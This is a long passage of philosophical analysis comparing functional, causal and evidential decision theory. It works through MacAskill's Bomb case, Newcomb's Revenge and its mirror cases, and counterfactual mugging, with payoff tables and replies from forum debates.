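In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, a follower of FDT who sees that box B is full still leaves the $1,000 in box A behind. Schwarz calls this advice "insane". In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he says the same about FDT's advice to refuse to pay a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting people. In his example, the victim can avoid ruin by paying $1 once, and she is certain that she will never be in a similar position again, so refusing can't deter anyone. Schwarz objects that she has already received the threat, so she can no longer choose not to be blackmailed.

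He concedes that this is a weak objection, since neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. But he denies that followers of FDT clearly do better, since an agent who can already see the million leaves with more if she follows CDT. In the comments, Schwarz accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. He prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. By that test, he thinks selfish followers of CDT generally do better.

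Following FDT kills the agent in MacAskill's Bomb, whereas in the transparent-box Newcomb problem it costs her only $1,000 and she still receives $1 million.

### The boxes and the note

MacAskill describes two open boxes, of which the agent must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if the agent takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of the agent to predict which box she would take. The predictor put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and put nothing there if she predicted Left. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left.

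The agent is the last person in the universe. She has a happy life, and she knows that she will never meet anyone again or face another choice that somebody has predicted, so she has no reputation to protect and no future bargains to consider.

| | Forecast was Left, so there is no bomb | Forecast was Right, so Left holds a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes Left | Lives and pays nothing | Burns to death |
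| Agent takes Right | Lives and pays $100 | Lives and pays $100 |

A follower of CDT sees that taking Left would cause her death, so she takes Right. A follower of EDT also takes Right, because she knows about the bomb and so taking Left would be a sure sign that she was about to die.

A follower of FDT asks what would follow from each output of her decision procedure. If it outputs "Right", the simulated agent almost certainly took Right too, and she pays $100. If it outputs "Left", the simulated agent almost certainly took Left, so there is no bomb and she pays nothing. She therefore takes Left, even though she can see the bomb there.

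MacAskill thinks this breaks a rule that any plausible decision theory must obey. Under this rule, called Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would yield should choose the act that yields the most utility. Expected utility is a way of handling uncertainty, and MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that nobody needs it when there is none. He answers the objection that a careful reasoner is never completely certain what a box contains by arguing that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to her evidence, and that a similar rule for near-certainty would work just as well.

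The case works only if the predictor can make mistakes. If she were infallible, an agent who would take Left could never find a bomb there. A commenter on Schwarz's blog objected that the situations in his examples where CDT does better are logically impossible if the predictors are perfect. Schwarz replied that he had meant fallible predictors.

MacAskill's description also doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw, which affects FDT's advice. If she saw no bomb, the real agent can be disposed to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. The predictor will almost always expect her to take Left, so she will almost always pay nothing, and if she does find a bomb she can save herself for $100. Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, pointed out in a comment under MacAskill's critique that UDT recommends Right in this version.

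If the predictor always left an honest note saying what it expected the agent to do after reading it, a contrary agent could do the opposite, and the predictor would nearly always be wrong about her. Commenters raised this problem under *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), a forum post that defends FDT's advice in Bomb.

Both difficulties disappear if the predictor forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left and a note that predicts Right. She creates that scene if she forecasts Right and leaves Left empty if she forecasts Left. The contrary agent would take Left on reading such a note, so that agent finds no bomb. The objection to FDT depends on this version of Bomb, because here FDT does recommend Left to an agent who can see the bomb.

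### What each disposition costs

Let e be the predictor's error rate, and let D be the dollar value the agent places on avoiding this death. An agent disposed to take Left finds a bomb there with probability e, so her disposition costs her e × D on average. A disposition to take Right costs almost exactly $100 on average, since she could take Left for free in the rare case where the predictor misjudges her and leaves it empty. The disposition to take Left is better as long as D is below about 100/e. With MacAskill's error rate of 10⁻²⁴, that limit is $10²⁶, or a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

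A less accurate predictor changes FDT's advice. For an agent who values avoiding death at $10 million, the figures are:

| Predictor's error rate | Average cost of being disposed to take Left | Cost of being disposed to take Right | FDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 | $100 | Take Left |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 | Either |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $100 | Take Right |

The agent sees the same bomb in every row, and CDT and EDT always recommend Right. FDT's recommendation changes between rows because it depends on how likely it was, before the boxes were filled, that an agent who takes Left would find a bomb.

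Someone who considers death infinitely bad would take Right whatever the error rate, even if she followed FDT. But she could never accept any risk of death for a finite benefit, so she could not cross a road to buy lunch.

One commenter under MacAskill's critique suspected that the example is persuasive because of a general bias about tiny risks of terrible outcomes. He imagined a button that pays $100 but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death whoever presses it. He thought most people would refuse to press it, for reasons that have nothing to do with FDT. He suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate.

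Suppose the bomb is replaced with a $1,000 fine, Right still costs $100, and the predictor errs 1% of the time. Of 100 Left-takers, one pays $1,000 on average and the others pay nothing, while 100 Right-takers pay about $10,000 between them. FDT recommends Left, which sounds sensible in this version. But the recommendation still violates Guaranteed Payoffs, because an agent who can see the fine in Left pays $1,000 when she could have paid $100. The objection has the same logic in the original case, though the bomb makes it more vivid.

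Suppose 10²⁴ agents of each kind face MacAskill's version. On average, one Left-taker sees a bomb and burns to death, and the other Left-takers live and pay nothing. Every Right-taker lives and pays $100, which comes to $10²⁶ in total. Most people choosing a disposition before the predictor began work would probably want to be Left-takers. But almost everyone who sees a bomb is a Right-taker, who survives by paying $100.

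### Why calling Bomb unfair does not help

Defenders of FDT can dismiss as unfair the mind reader who pays people for following EDT, but Bomb appears to pass Yudkowsky and Soares's test for a fair problem. The agent has accurate beliefs about the rules, the error rate and the bomb. The predictor responds only to what she would do with these two boxes, whichever theory leads her to do it. It would treat a follower of CDT who had bound herself to take Left the same way as a follower of FDT. One supporter of taking Left has agreed that the problem is fair, because followers of every theory face the same boxes and odds.

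The published definition of a fair problem does not exclude rare events, although a commenter under *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* thought Bomb unfair because its scene occurs in almost none of the possible futures. Excluding rare events would be awkward, because the predictor in Newcomb's problem also makes mistakes, and nobody calls that problem unfair to the one-boxers who occasionally find an empty box.

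On average, agents who take Left in Bomb do far better than those who take Right, so Bomb is not the counterexample that Yudkowsky and Soares say they have never found. This leaves open whether that average gives an agent any reason to take Left when she already knows she is the exception.

### Judging the choice from before the boxes were filled

Demski answers that it does, because Left is clearly the better policy under his rule of using the earlier probabilities. He thinks an agent who objects that she now knows about the bomb is like a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour, lost, and complains that the bet no longer looks rational. Vaniver, a commenter who helped edit *Cheating Death in Damascus*, compares the critics to people who mock plane crash victims for boarding a plane that was going to crash.

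The agent in Bomb can still take Right, whereas the gambler can't take back her bet and the passenger can't get off the plane. Because the boxes are open, the agent also knows before she chooses that taking Left will kill her. If they were closed, taking Left would be an excellent gamble, and a critic of FDT could recommend it.

A critic commenting under Heighn's *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* suggested following FDT except where doing so means burning to death. This amendment would not secure the good outcome it seems to offer in all trillion trillion cases, because the predictor forecasts what the agent will do on seeing a bomb, and an agent with this exception would take Right. She would therefore nearly always find a bomb and pay $100, like a follower of CDT. Heighn's defence of Left depends on this point. He asks which output of the decision procedure leads to the best outcome,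 and no output lets the agent both take the free box and avoid the bomb if the predictor makes a mistake.

Demski adds that the theories differ on what the decision problem is. Suppose nobody has predicted anything, and an agent finds a bomb in one box and a $100 charge on the other. FDT recommends Right. Under CDT and EDT, this is the same problem as Bomb, because the agent knows the same things about what each act would bring. Under FDT the two problems are entirely different, because in Bomb the agent's way of choosing also affected whether there would be a bomb.

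Demski also describes the disagreement in terms of game theory, treating Bomb as a single-player game that starts before the forecast and branches on what the predictor expects. FDT selects the strategy with the best average result from the start of the game, while CDT requires each move to be the best at the point where the player makes it, even at points that her strategy makes very unlikely. This description does not require supposing anything mathematically impossible, so he thinks the case for Left does not depend on the least developed part of FDT.

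Guaranteed Payoffs also has unwelcome consequences in less unusual cases. When the stranger whom Yudkowsky's driver rescues from the desert reaches town, she is certain that keeping her $100 would leave her richer. Guaranteed Payoffs therefore requires her to keep the money, and a driver who can foresee that she would keep it leaves her in the desert.

Vaniver gives a milder example. A good predictor bets $2 against the agent's $1 on a fair coin, but he pays when she wins only if he predicts that she would have paid had she lost. An agent who would pay gains 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 on average. Once she has lost, she knows that backing out would save her $1, so under Guaranteed Payoffs she should back out. An agent who follows this principle ends up with $0 however the coin lands, because the predictor foresees that she would back out and doesn't pay her when she wins.

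MacAskill's supporters can accept these sums and still think that refusing to pay is rational once the agent has reached town or lost the bet. A critic of FDT who would pay the driver needs another way to distinguish the cases. One such critic, commenting under *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, pointed out that the stranger has received her life and is paying a small price for it, while the agent in Bomb would give up her life and has received nothing. Heighn's side replied that in both cases the act comes too late to cause the benefit. That is true, but only the stranger has benefited from her disposition.

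### The reply that you may be the simulation

Some defenders of taking Left deny that the agent knows she will burn if she does. The predictor ran a simulation of her, and for its forecast to be reliable, the simulated agent must have seen what the real one would see. An agent who sees the bomb may therefore be the simulated one. In that case, taking Left hurts nobody and leads the predictor to leave the real box empty.

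*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* develops this reply with a case called Identical Rooms. Someone wakes in one of two identical white rooms, chosen by a fair coin, and is offered a box. It holds $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so she should take it. Asking what she should do if the coin landed tails would be pointless, since she can't tell whether it did. On this view, MacAskill makes the same mistake when he writes that the agent takes Left "in the full knowledge" that she will burn.

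Bentham's Bulldog has two answers. The first is that the critic can stipulate that the simulation is not conscious. The agent knows she is conscious, so she knows she is not the simulation. A commenter under MacAskill's critique had already suggested, against this move, that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent might have to be conscious itself. The second answer is that decision theory normally assumes a self-interested agent. If she is the simulation, she has no selfish reason to save somebody else $100.

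Even an agent who cares about the real agent's money need not take Left. Suppose she follows CDT, values avoiding death at $10 million and expects to take Right. The simulated agent and the real one will both see a bomb, so she might give herself an even chance of being either. Taking Left would save the real agent $100 if she is the simulation and cost nearly $10 million if she is the real agent, so she takes Right. If she instead expects to take Left, the simulated agent sees a bomb every time and the real agent almost never does. She should then be almost certain that she is the simulation, which makes Left the better choice. The possibility that she is simulated therefore supports whichever choice she already expects to make.

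The reply also depends on how the predictor works. A commenter under *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* imagined a predictor who deduces the agent's choice by analysing her brain, without running a simulation. The agent then has little reason to think that she is a simulation. He thought that FDT would still recommend Left, since the prediction still depends on how she decides. If so, the possibility that she is simulated can make FDT's advice easier to accept, but it is not the reason for the advice.

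Another version of the reply does not require a simulated person. A commenter defending UDT under *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* argued that critics misread the problem when they assume the scene is real. A policy specifies a response to every possible observation, including observations that never occur, and a predictor can look up those responses. Suppose a program cooperates in its first game and afterwards copies its opponent's last move. If it were shown a record of a hundred rounds in which it defected while its opponent cooperated, it would cooperate, although no such history could have happened. In the same way, an agent who would take Left has a response to the bomb that she will almost certainly never have to carry out.

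The critic answered that an agent who sees a bomb should believe that there is one. If something in the story has to be false, she should first doubt that the predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. Within the story, she knows that the bomb is there and that the predictor is that reliable, so she is the rare exception, and the reply gives her no further reason to take Left.

### Selfish values

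Wei Dai thinks one version of the objection succeeds against UDT. Suppose the simulated agent does see a bomb, and the agent is selfish, caring only about what happens to *her*, whether she is real or simulated. If she is the simulation, her existence ends as soon as she chooses, so the choice does not matter to her. If she is real, taking Left burns her. Right is therefore at least as good for her in either case.

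UDT cannot represent these selfish values. It assigns utility to complete histories of the world, and such a history does not specify which person in it is "me". A follower of UDT must therefore care about what happens to her copies as well as herself. Wei Dai considers this a problem for a theory meant for humans, who plausibly have such values. He does not think it matters for designing an AI, since nobody needs to give an AI these values.

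A commenter replied that even this selfish person, before opening her eyes, would want to commit to taking Left, and that she takes Right only because she failed to make that commitment. Wei Dai answered that she did not make it and that, given her values, taking Right is now rational. The commenter agreed.

He then suggested she could adopt UDT after seeing the bomb and count only the copies who had also seen it without committing themselves. UDT would then recommend Right. Wei Dai accepted this but thought she would no longer be selfish in the original way, so she might reasonably hesitate to make that change to her values.

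### Good dispositions and rational acts

Bentham's Bulldog offers another case, in which a predictor puts everyone into a deep sleep and simulates each person. She wakes only the people she predicts will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later for no benefit. Her predictions are 99.9% accurate, and waking up is very good for the sleeper. FDT recommends cutting off the leg when the time comes. Bentham's Bulldog finds this crazy, because cutting off the leg can't make someone who has already been awake for thirty years any more likely to have woken up.

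In this case, defenders of FDT cannot reply that its followers almost never face the bad choice. Out of 1,000 followers, 999 wake up and later cut off a leg, while out of 1,000 people who would refuse to cut off a leg, only one wakes up. But the people who lose a leg have had thirty years of life in return, so their position resembles that of the stranger who pays her driver. In Bomb, by contrast, the bad choice almost never arises, but an agent who faces it has gained nothing from her disposition.

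Bentham's Bulldog accepts that a disposition to take Left, or to cut off the leg, can be good to have, but denies that this makes the act rational. MacAskill draws the same distinction with what he calls global CDT, which applies CDT's standard to characters and rules as well as to acts. On this view, it can be good to be a person who cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas even though defecting is the right act. In Bomb, being disposed to take Left would be good before the forecast, but once the bomb is there, the correct act would be to take Right.

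Demski replies that if one can evaluate anything by its effects, one can also evaluate the output that an algorithm gives when its input is the scene in Bomb. Changing that output would change the simulation too, so even global CDT would rank the output "Left" higher. The agent then has one verdict on her output and another on her act, and she can follow only one. Heighn thinks she should follow the verdict on her output. He wants a decision theory to produce the most utility over an agent's lifetime, even if it sometimes recommends a strange act.

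Other defenders interpret FDT's advice as keeping a commitment. Everyone agrees that it can help to bind oneself in advance, as when a country deters a nuclear attack by committing to strike back. An agent could make one general commitment to do whatever it would have been best to commit to beforehand. In Bomb, she would then take Left out of loyalty to her earlier self, much as someone might keep a promise that had become painful. She would not have to believe that she could change the past, or even that taking Left was rational in the ordinary sense.

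This makes the choice easier to understand, but it no longer contradicts the critics' main claim that taking Left is not rational. It also gives the agent an obligation that MacAskill's story does not mention. She has made no promise to anyone, and breaking the supposed commitment would cost her $100 and save her life.

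## Problems that pay for what you would do in a different problem

The predictor in Bomb responds to what the agent would do with the two boxes in front of her. A critic of FDT can instead describe a predictor who responds to what the agent would do with a different pair. *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory*, a forum post by Geropy dated 2 May 2019, describes such a case and calls it the Inverse Newcomb's Problem. It is the same as Newcomb's problem, except that the predictor put the million in box B only if she predicted that the agent would take both boxes in the ordinary version.

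Schwarz describes the same case in a 2022 blog post, *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, and calls it Newcomb's Revenge. The idea is older than either post, since one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples of an unfair problem was a mind reader who pays people on this basis.

In Newcomb's Revenge, what the agent does with the boxes has no bearing on the forecast, so followers of CDT and FDT both take both boxes. Their payoffs differ because they would act differently in Newcomb's problem. If the forecasts are correct, an agent who meets each problem once gets the following:

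| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower of CDT | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,002,000 |
| Follower of FDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Each agent gets the million once. The follower of CDT finishes $1,000 ahead because she takes box A both times, while the follower of FDT takes it only once. The predictor's accuracy does not affect the totals, as long as it is the same in both problems. At 99%, the follower of CDT averages $11,000 and $991,000, and the follower of FDT averages $990,000 and $11,000, so their totals are still $1,002,000 and $1,001,000.

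### The symmetry argument

Schwarz uses this case to criticise an argument for one-boxing. Many of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class argued that committing oneself to one-boxing makes it likely that the million will be there, which is not how followers of EDT reason. Like other two-boxers, Schwarz accepts this argument for an agent who can bind herself before the forecast, but he adds that she would then be carrying out a plan blindly when she reached the boxes, with nothing left to decide.

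But usually the agent does not know beforehand that she will face the problem. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn recommends that people bind themselves anyway, in case they ever face it. Schwarz regards FDT as one of several theories that generalise this advice, by telling agents to choose the acts that successful agents are disposed to choose. The advice seems harmless if a disposition to one-box matters only in Newcomb's problem, where it helps. But in Newcomb's Revenge the same disposition costs the agent a million dollars. Schwarz finds neither problem more far-fetched, and concludes that without more information about the world we cannot say which disposition would be better for us.

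He expects defenders of FDT to call Newcomb's Revenge unfair. He replies that if rewarding a disposition is unfair, then Newcomb's problem is unfair too. The predictor in Newcomb's problem gives a million to anyone she believes is disposed to one-box, and the predictor in Newcomb's Revenge does the same for anyone she believes is disposed to two-box.

A reader asked whether a follower of FDT would simply commit to taking one box in Newcomb's problem and both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. She would, but it wouldn't help. As Schwarz answered, everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, and people committed to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem get only $1,000 from those boxes.

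### An agent who knows about both problems

Geropy's totals assume that the FDT follower takes one box in Newcomb's problem even though the predictor will use this against her in Newcomb's Revenge. A commenter under *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory* objected that she would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if someone told her that her winnings depended on the inverse problem. Her choice should therefore depend on how likely she thinks the predictor is to use it in each problem.

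Suppose the agent knows that both problems occur and that the predictor predicts by simulation. She is told that she is facing Newcomb's problem. She may really be facing it, or she may be in a simulation that the predictor is running to decide how to fill the boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. Let q be the probability that she is in the simulation for Newcomb's Revenge. Assume that the predictor makes no mistakes and that the agent wants the real person to get as much money as possible.

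With probability 1 − q, the problem is what it seems to be, and one-boxing brings $1,000,000 while two-boxing brings $1,000. With probability q, answering "one box" leaves the real person in Newcomb's Revenge with $1,000, while answering "both boxes" gets her $1,001,000. One-boxing is therefore better when (1 − q) × $999,000 is greater than q × $1,000,000, that is, when q is below about 0.49975. The threshold is slightly below one half because a one-boxer gives up the $1,000 in box A. With a 99% accurate predictor, the threshold falls only to about 0.49974.

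| q | Average payoff from answering "one box" | Average payoff from answering "both boxes" | FDT's advice in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $900,100 | $101,000 | One box |
| 0.5 | $500,500 | $501,000 | Both boxes |
| 0.9 | $100,900 | $901,000 | Both boxes |

A follower of CDT who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem always gets the average in the third column. At even odds, the informed follower of FDT also takes both boxes, so she gets the same $1,002,000 over one problem of each kind. She does better on average than the follower of CDT when q is below the threshold, and they tie when it is above. She can still be unlucky. At q = 0.1 she one-boxes, and she gets only $1,000 in the one case in ten where the predictor used her answer for Newcomb's Revenge.

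For FDT to lose on average, its follower must either not know about Newcomb's Revenge or be wrong about how common it is. If she believes that q is 0.1 when it is 0.9, she one-boxes and averages $800,100 less than a follower of CDT. But if q is one half, a follower of FDT who has never heard of Newcomb's Revenge averages only $500 less. So if an agent has no idea which problem is more common and sets q at one half, her choice hardly matters.

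The same calculation works if the predictor learns the agent's answer by examining her brain, without simulating anyone. Then q is the proportion of these problems that are Newcomb's Revenge, and the agent must decide how she would answer Newcomb's problem before she knows which problem she will face.

Ignorance is harmful because of how FDT handles information. jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, explains that the theory's formula fixes the output of the FDT algorithm on particular inputs, which are the agent's probabilities, her diagram of what depends on what, and her observations. Someone who is certain that she is in Newcomb's problem gives the algorithm different inputs from someone who is looking at the boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. By the time the second person understands her situation, no output on her own inputs can change the output on the first person's. (jessicata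 doubts that there is any fact about what else would be different if a program's output were different. If that is right, FDT is ill-defined, and so are the calculations of what it recommends, including those that favour it.)

### Whether Newcomb's Revenge is a decision problem at all

Several commenters told Geropy that the inverse problem contains no real dilemma. One suggested that, in effect, a predictor scans the agent's brain, gives her $1,001,000 if she would two-box in Newcomb's problem and $1,000 if she would not, and leaves. Geropy accepted this and regretted calling the case a "problem", but thought that calling it a "scenario" would not affect the argument. Geropy's point was that the scenario was just as likely as Newcomb's problem and clearly favoured two-boxers.

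Geropy then tried to reduce Newcomb's problem in the same way. The predictor scans the agent's brain, hands her at most $1,000 if she would two-box and at least $1,000,000 if she would one-box, and flies off. This accurately summarizes the payoffs when the forecast is correct. A commenter objected that the description must be incomplete, because if the agent never chose between boxes, the predictor would have no choice to forecast.

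The commenter argued that Newcomb's problem can be described without mentioning any other problem. The predictor fills box B if she expects the agent to take one box "in this case", and a simple diagram of the possible moves can represent the whole game. Describing the inverse problem requires naming Newcomb's problem or including its diagram. Including the diagram combines the two problems into one larger problem, and the commenter claimed that FDT gives the right answer there. The table of values for q supports this claim, provided the agent knows she is playing the larger game.

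So Schwarz overlooks a difference between the two problems. The predictor forecast the choice that the agent now faces in Newcomb's problem, but not in Newcomb's Revenge. A follower of CDT can accept this and still deny that it matters, because in both problems the predictor has left and the agent can no longer cause the million to be there. *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, another forum post, illustrates how little it can matter that an outcome would be better. Someone who has fallen off the Empire State Building would prefer to float down from the fifth floor, and according to "Floating Decision Theory" she should, but floating is not one of her options. Two-boxers say much the same about getting the million once box B is empty. The comparison fits Newcomb's Revenge better, because none of the agent's options there has anything to do with the million.

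FDT and CDT give the same advice about the boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, so bad advice about those boxes cannot explain why a follower of FDT ends up poorer. If FDT is to blame for her loss, the fault must lie in what it tells her to do in Newcomb's problem, and that advice was already in dispute.

### Where one problem ends

In some of the favourite cases of FDT's defenders, a predictor pays for what the agent would have done in other circumstances, so they can't easily adopt the convenient rule that a fair predictor never does this. One of Geropy's commenters gave the example of counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin and tells the agent that it landed tails. She explains that if it had landed heads, she would have paid the agent $1,000,000, but only if she had predicted that the agent would hand over $1,000 on hearing all this after tails. She now asks for the $1,000.

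An agent who would pay gains 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 on average, and one who would refuse gains nothing. A follower of CDT refuses, because the coin has already landed tails and paying can only make her poorer. FDT's advice depends on which version of the theory is used. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) points to a footnote in which Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that first finds the best policy and then acts on it. That version evaluates policies before taking the agent's observations into account, so it still gives heads a probability of one half and recommends paying.

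The commenter thought that Geropy's problem was "cheaty" and that counterfactual mugging was not, but he wasn't sure why. He suggested that the payoff in counterfactual mugging depends on what the agent would have done if another part of the same problem had gone differently, while the payoff in the inverse problem depends on what she would have done in a separate problem.

This suggestion requires a way to tell where one problem ends and the next begins, but the same events can be divided differently. Counterfactual mugging could be described as two problems. In the first, a predictor pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would give away $1,000 in the second. In the second, a stranger asks for $1,000 and offers nothing in return. Described this way, the first problem looks as arbitrary as Newcomb's Revenge. Newcomb's problem and Newcomb's Revenge could also be joined into a single game, in which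 the predictor tells the agent the rules and tosses a coin, then sets up Newcomb's problem after heads and Newcomb's Revenge after tails. If counterfactual mugging is fair, this game seems fair too. FDT's best policy in this game is to take both boxes whichever way the coin lands, which earns $501,000 on average, the same as following CDT.

The agent's knowledge seems to be a better guide than where we draw the boundaries. On this test, a problem includes every payoff that the agent knows depends on the choice she is making. In counterfactual mugging, the agent learns before she answers how her answer affects the payoff after heads. In the game with the coin, she knows that the predictor will use her answer to Newcomb's problem in both branches. In Geropy's original version, she does not know when she answers Newcomb's problem that a second payoff depends on her answer.

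Critics of FDT can consider counterfactual mugging a fair problem and still reject FDT's advice in it. They can say that an agent who has already seen tails should keep her $1,000, for the same reason that they would take Right in Bomb.

### Deceiving the simulated agent

The argument resumed in 2026 with Bentham's Bulldog's example of a box that holds $1,000,000 only for people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. There is no visible $1,000 beside the box, so there is no decision to make. Over one ordinary Newcomb problem and one of these, a follower of CDT gets a total of $1,001,000 and a follower of FDT gets $1,000,000, so the $1,000 difference remains.

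He does not claim that this makes CDT the better theory. In an earlier post, *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, he called it "totally irrelevant" that one can imagine a demon who pays the followers of one theory. He offers the box as an argument only against people who consider winnings relevant.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* replies by setting out four conditions for a standard decision problem:

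1. The agent gets to make decisions.
2. Predictors can simulate her perfectly.
3. She knows everything about the situation in advance, including which simulations of her there might be.
4. Predictors can respond to her simulated actions but have no information about her decision theory.

The post then applies FDT to Newcomb's Revenge under these conditions. The simulated agent, who is told that she is in Newcomb's problem, and the real agent in front of the boxes each make a decision. If both two-box, the real agent gets the maximum of $1,001,000, so FDT recommends two-boxing in both decisions. This is the earlier calculation with q equal to 1. To make FDT lose, the predictor has to convince the simulated agent that she is in an ordinary Newcomb's problem, which violates the third condition.

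A commenter thought it reasonable to require the real agent to be well informed, but saw no reason to require this of the simulated agent. If the simulated agent knew that she was simulated, the predictor could no longer use her behaviour to predict what the real agent would do. The post's author replied that neither agent needs to know whether she is simulated, and that both need only have the same correct beliefs about which simulations might exist.

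The author illustrated this with two games with very different stakes. In Mini Newcomb, the visible box holds $1 and the other box may hold $1,000. In Bloody Revenge, the amounts are $1 million and $1 billion, and the billion is there only for agents who would two-box in Mini Newcomb. An agent who knows that her answer might be for either game could lose at most $999 by two-boxing in Mini Newcomb, but could gain $1 billion. By the same calculation as before, she should take one box only if the chance that her answer is for Bloody Revenge is below about one in a million. The author concluded that FDT has no single answer to Mini Newcomb until one specifies which problems are in play and how much weight each has.

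This is a substantial concession, because defenders usually present one-boxing as FDT's answer to Newcomb's problem, and it is the answer only for an agent who thinks that few predictors will penalise her for it in other problems. CDT's advice also depends on such beliefs, but less. Another commenter argued that the four conditions remove the disagreement between CDT and FDT altogether. On this view, a follower of CDT who might be the simulated agent has the same reason as General Thud to take one box. This holds only if she, like him, cares about what the real agent gets.

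Calling Newcomb's Revenge deceptive also fits only some versions of the story. Schwarz says that the predictor has tried to detect what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem, but doesn't say how. If the predictor uses a brain scan, nobody has been told anything false. The agent knows which problem she is in, and she really would have taken one box in Newcomb's problem. A defender of FDT can still object that the payoff depends on what the agent would choose in a different problem.

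### Mirror cases that cancel out

The second part of the reply concedes that predictors may deceive people, but argues that this favours neither theory. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* describes another case, Newcomb's Apology, in which the predictor fills box B only if the agent would take one box in Newcomb's problem. Everyone again takes both boxes, but an FDT follower gets $1,001,000 and a CDT follower gets $1,000. One of Geropy's commenters had made the same point in 2019 with a case called "Inverse^2 Newcomb", which he considered the true mirror image of the inverse problem.

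Geropy had paired the inverse problem with Newcomb's problem itself. The choice of partner decides who wins, as one can see by listing every combination of what the predictor rewards and where she looks for it:

| The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B for people who would | Follower of FDT gets | Follower of CDT gets |
|---|---|---|
| One-box in this problem (Newcomb's problem) | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
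| Two-box in this problem | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two-box in Newcomb's problem (Newcomb's Revenge) | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One-box in Newcomb's problem (Newcomb's Apology) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The table assumes that the follower of FDT one-boxes in Newcomb's problem because she does not suspect that anyone else will use her answer. In the second case, the predictor rewards two-boxing in the problem at hand, so FDT also recommends two-boxing and the theories tie. If the four cases are equally likely, the follower of FDT averages $750,750 and the follower of CDT averages $501,000. The difference of $249,750 is a quarter of FDT's $999,000 advantage in Newcomb's problem, because the differences in Newcomb's Revenge and Newcomb's Apology cancel.

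Whether the gains and losses cancel depends on how probable each problem is. FDT's average lead over CDT is $999,000 times the probability of Newcomb's problem, plus $1,000,000 times the probability of Newcomb's Apology, minus $1,000,000 times the probability of Newcomb's Revenge. If the probabilities are 0.25 for each of the first two cases in the table, 0.4 for Newcomb's Revenge and 0.1 for Newcomb's Apology, the lead is $249,750 + $100,000 − $400,000 = −$50,250, so CDT does better on average.

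The descriptions of these cases do not guarantee that they are equally likely. Geropy argued that we cannot show that Newcomb's problem is more likely than its inverse, and then treated the two as equally likely. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* does the same with Newcomb's Revenge and Newcomb's Apology. Both treat a lack of evidence about which case is more common as evidence that they are equally common, and they reach opposite conclusions because they pair up different cases. Schwarz makes the weaker claim that we do not know which disposition would do better, which the existence of a mirror case does not refute.

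*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defends its weights with an analogy. Someone could imagine a world where torture is good because hidden daemons enjoy it, but nobody stops believing that torture is wrong on that account, partly because it is just as easy to imagine daemons who hate it. The analogy is imperfect because people have plenty of evidence about what torture is like in ordinary cases, and that evidence remains after the daemons cancel out. After Newcomb's Revenge and Newcomb's Apology cancel out, only Newcomb's problem remains, which even the post describes as rather contrived.

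A follower of FDT who knows the true weights does not need them to be equal. With the probabilities that put CDT ahead, she would see that a reputation for two-boxing was worth more than one for one-boxing, so she would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and tie with the follower of CDT. But she needs accurate beliefs about which predictors exist, and the commenter who asked why an AI should assume that it has such beliefs was not satisfied on this point. Ordinary life may provide some of the evidence, since a reader of Schwarz's post argued that people often reward others for being trustworthy, while vengeful demons are rare.

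## Whether anyone would meet such a problem

Critics and defenders of FDT each call the other side's examples unrealistic. This can mean that nobody could set the problem up, that it is possible but nobody is likely to face it, or that it is too unlikely for a theory's advice in it to matter. These claims need different evidence. A laboratory version of Newcomb's problem would show that the problem is possible, but not that anyone is likely to face it outside the laboratory. Even proof that it is rare would not settle whether a rare case can refute a theory.

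*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) quotes several philosophers who doubt that Newcomb's problem is realistic. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that no conceivable situation has all the features people naturally read into the problem. Ahmed's objection is about likelihood rather than possibility. He called a version with a 90% accurate predictor "science-fictional" and said that no real person would ever face it. Schwarz is also talking about likelihood when he calls Newcomb's Revenge no more far-fetched than Newcomb's problem. Bentham's Bulldog says the rarity of Bomb doesn't matter, because FDT's advice there is crazy anyway.

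### Staging the problem

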